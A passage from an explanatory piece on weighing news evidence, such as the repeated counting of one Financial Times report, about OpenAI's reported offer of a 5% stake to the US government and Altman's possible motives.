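A flat refusal from Anthropic or Google should lower the estimate, unless OpenAI then offered to go ahead alone. A new tax on AI companies should also lower it, because OpenAI could reasonably say the public was already getting its share. Another friendly remark from Trump should hardly change it, since he has made his interest clear.

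### Common errors in reading the reports

The 5% stake was a loose proposal, with no named fund, class of shares or date. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) described the two sides as edging "closer to a deal", although the Financial Times story behind it called the talks conceptual. Someone who read only the headline might have thought there was already a plan.

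Another error is to count one report several times. Reuters, Tom's Hardware, The Next Web and others relied on the Financial Times for the 5% figure. Treating five such articles as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the estimate from 10% to 78%, while counting the information once raises it to 18%. The June reports are better evidence that talks took place, because several newsrooms had their own sources and Trump confirmed the story, but those sources may have been the same few officials.

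The 5% report appeared six days after OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the offer looked like an attempt to get easier treatment from the government. That motive may explain why OpenAI pressed the idea that summer, but not where the idea came from, because Altman had raised it more than a year earlier.

In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby discuss both Altman's stated reason for the proposal, sharing the gains from AI with Americans, and the theory that he wanted to make friends in government. Either motive would lead him to propose something officials liked, so their approval is weak evidence for one over the other. The terms he accepts would be better evidence, because an executive who mainly wanted influence would have little reason to give the shares to a fund whose managers were independent of the officials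 who regulate AI, or to go ahead after those officials had lost interest.
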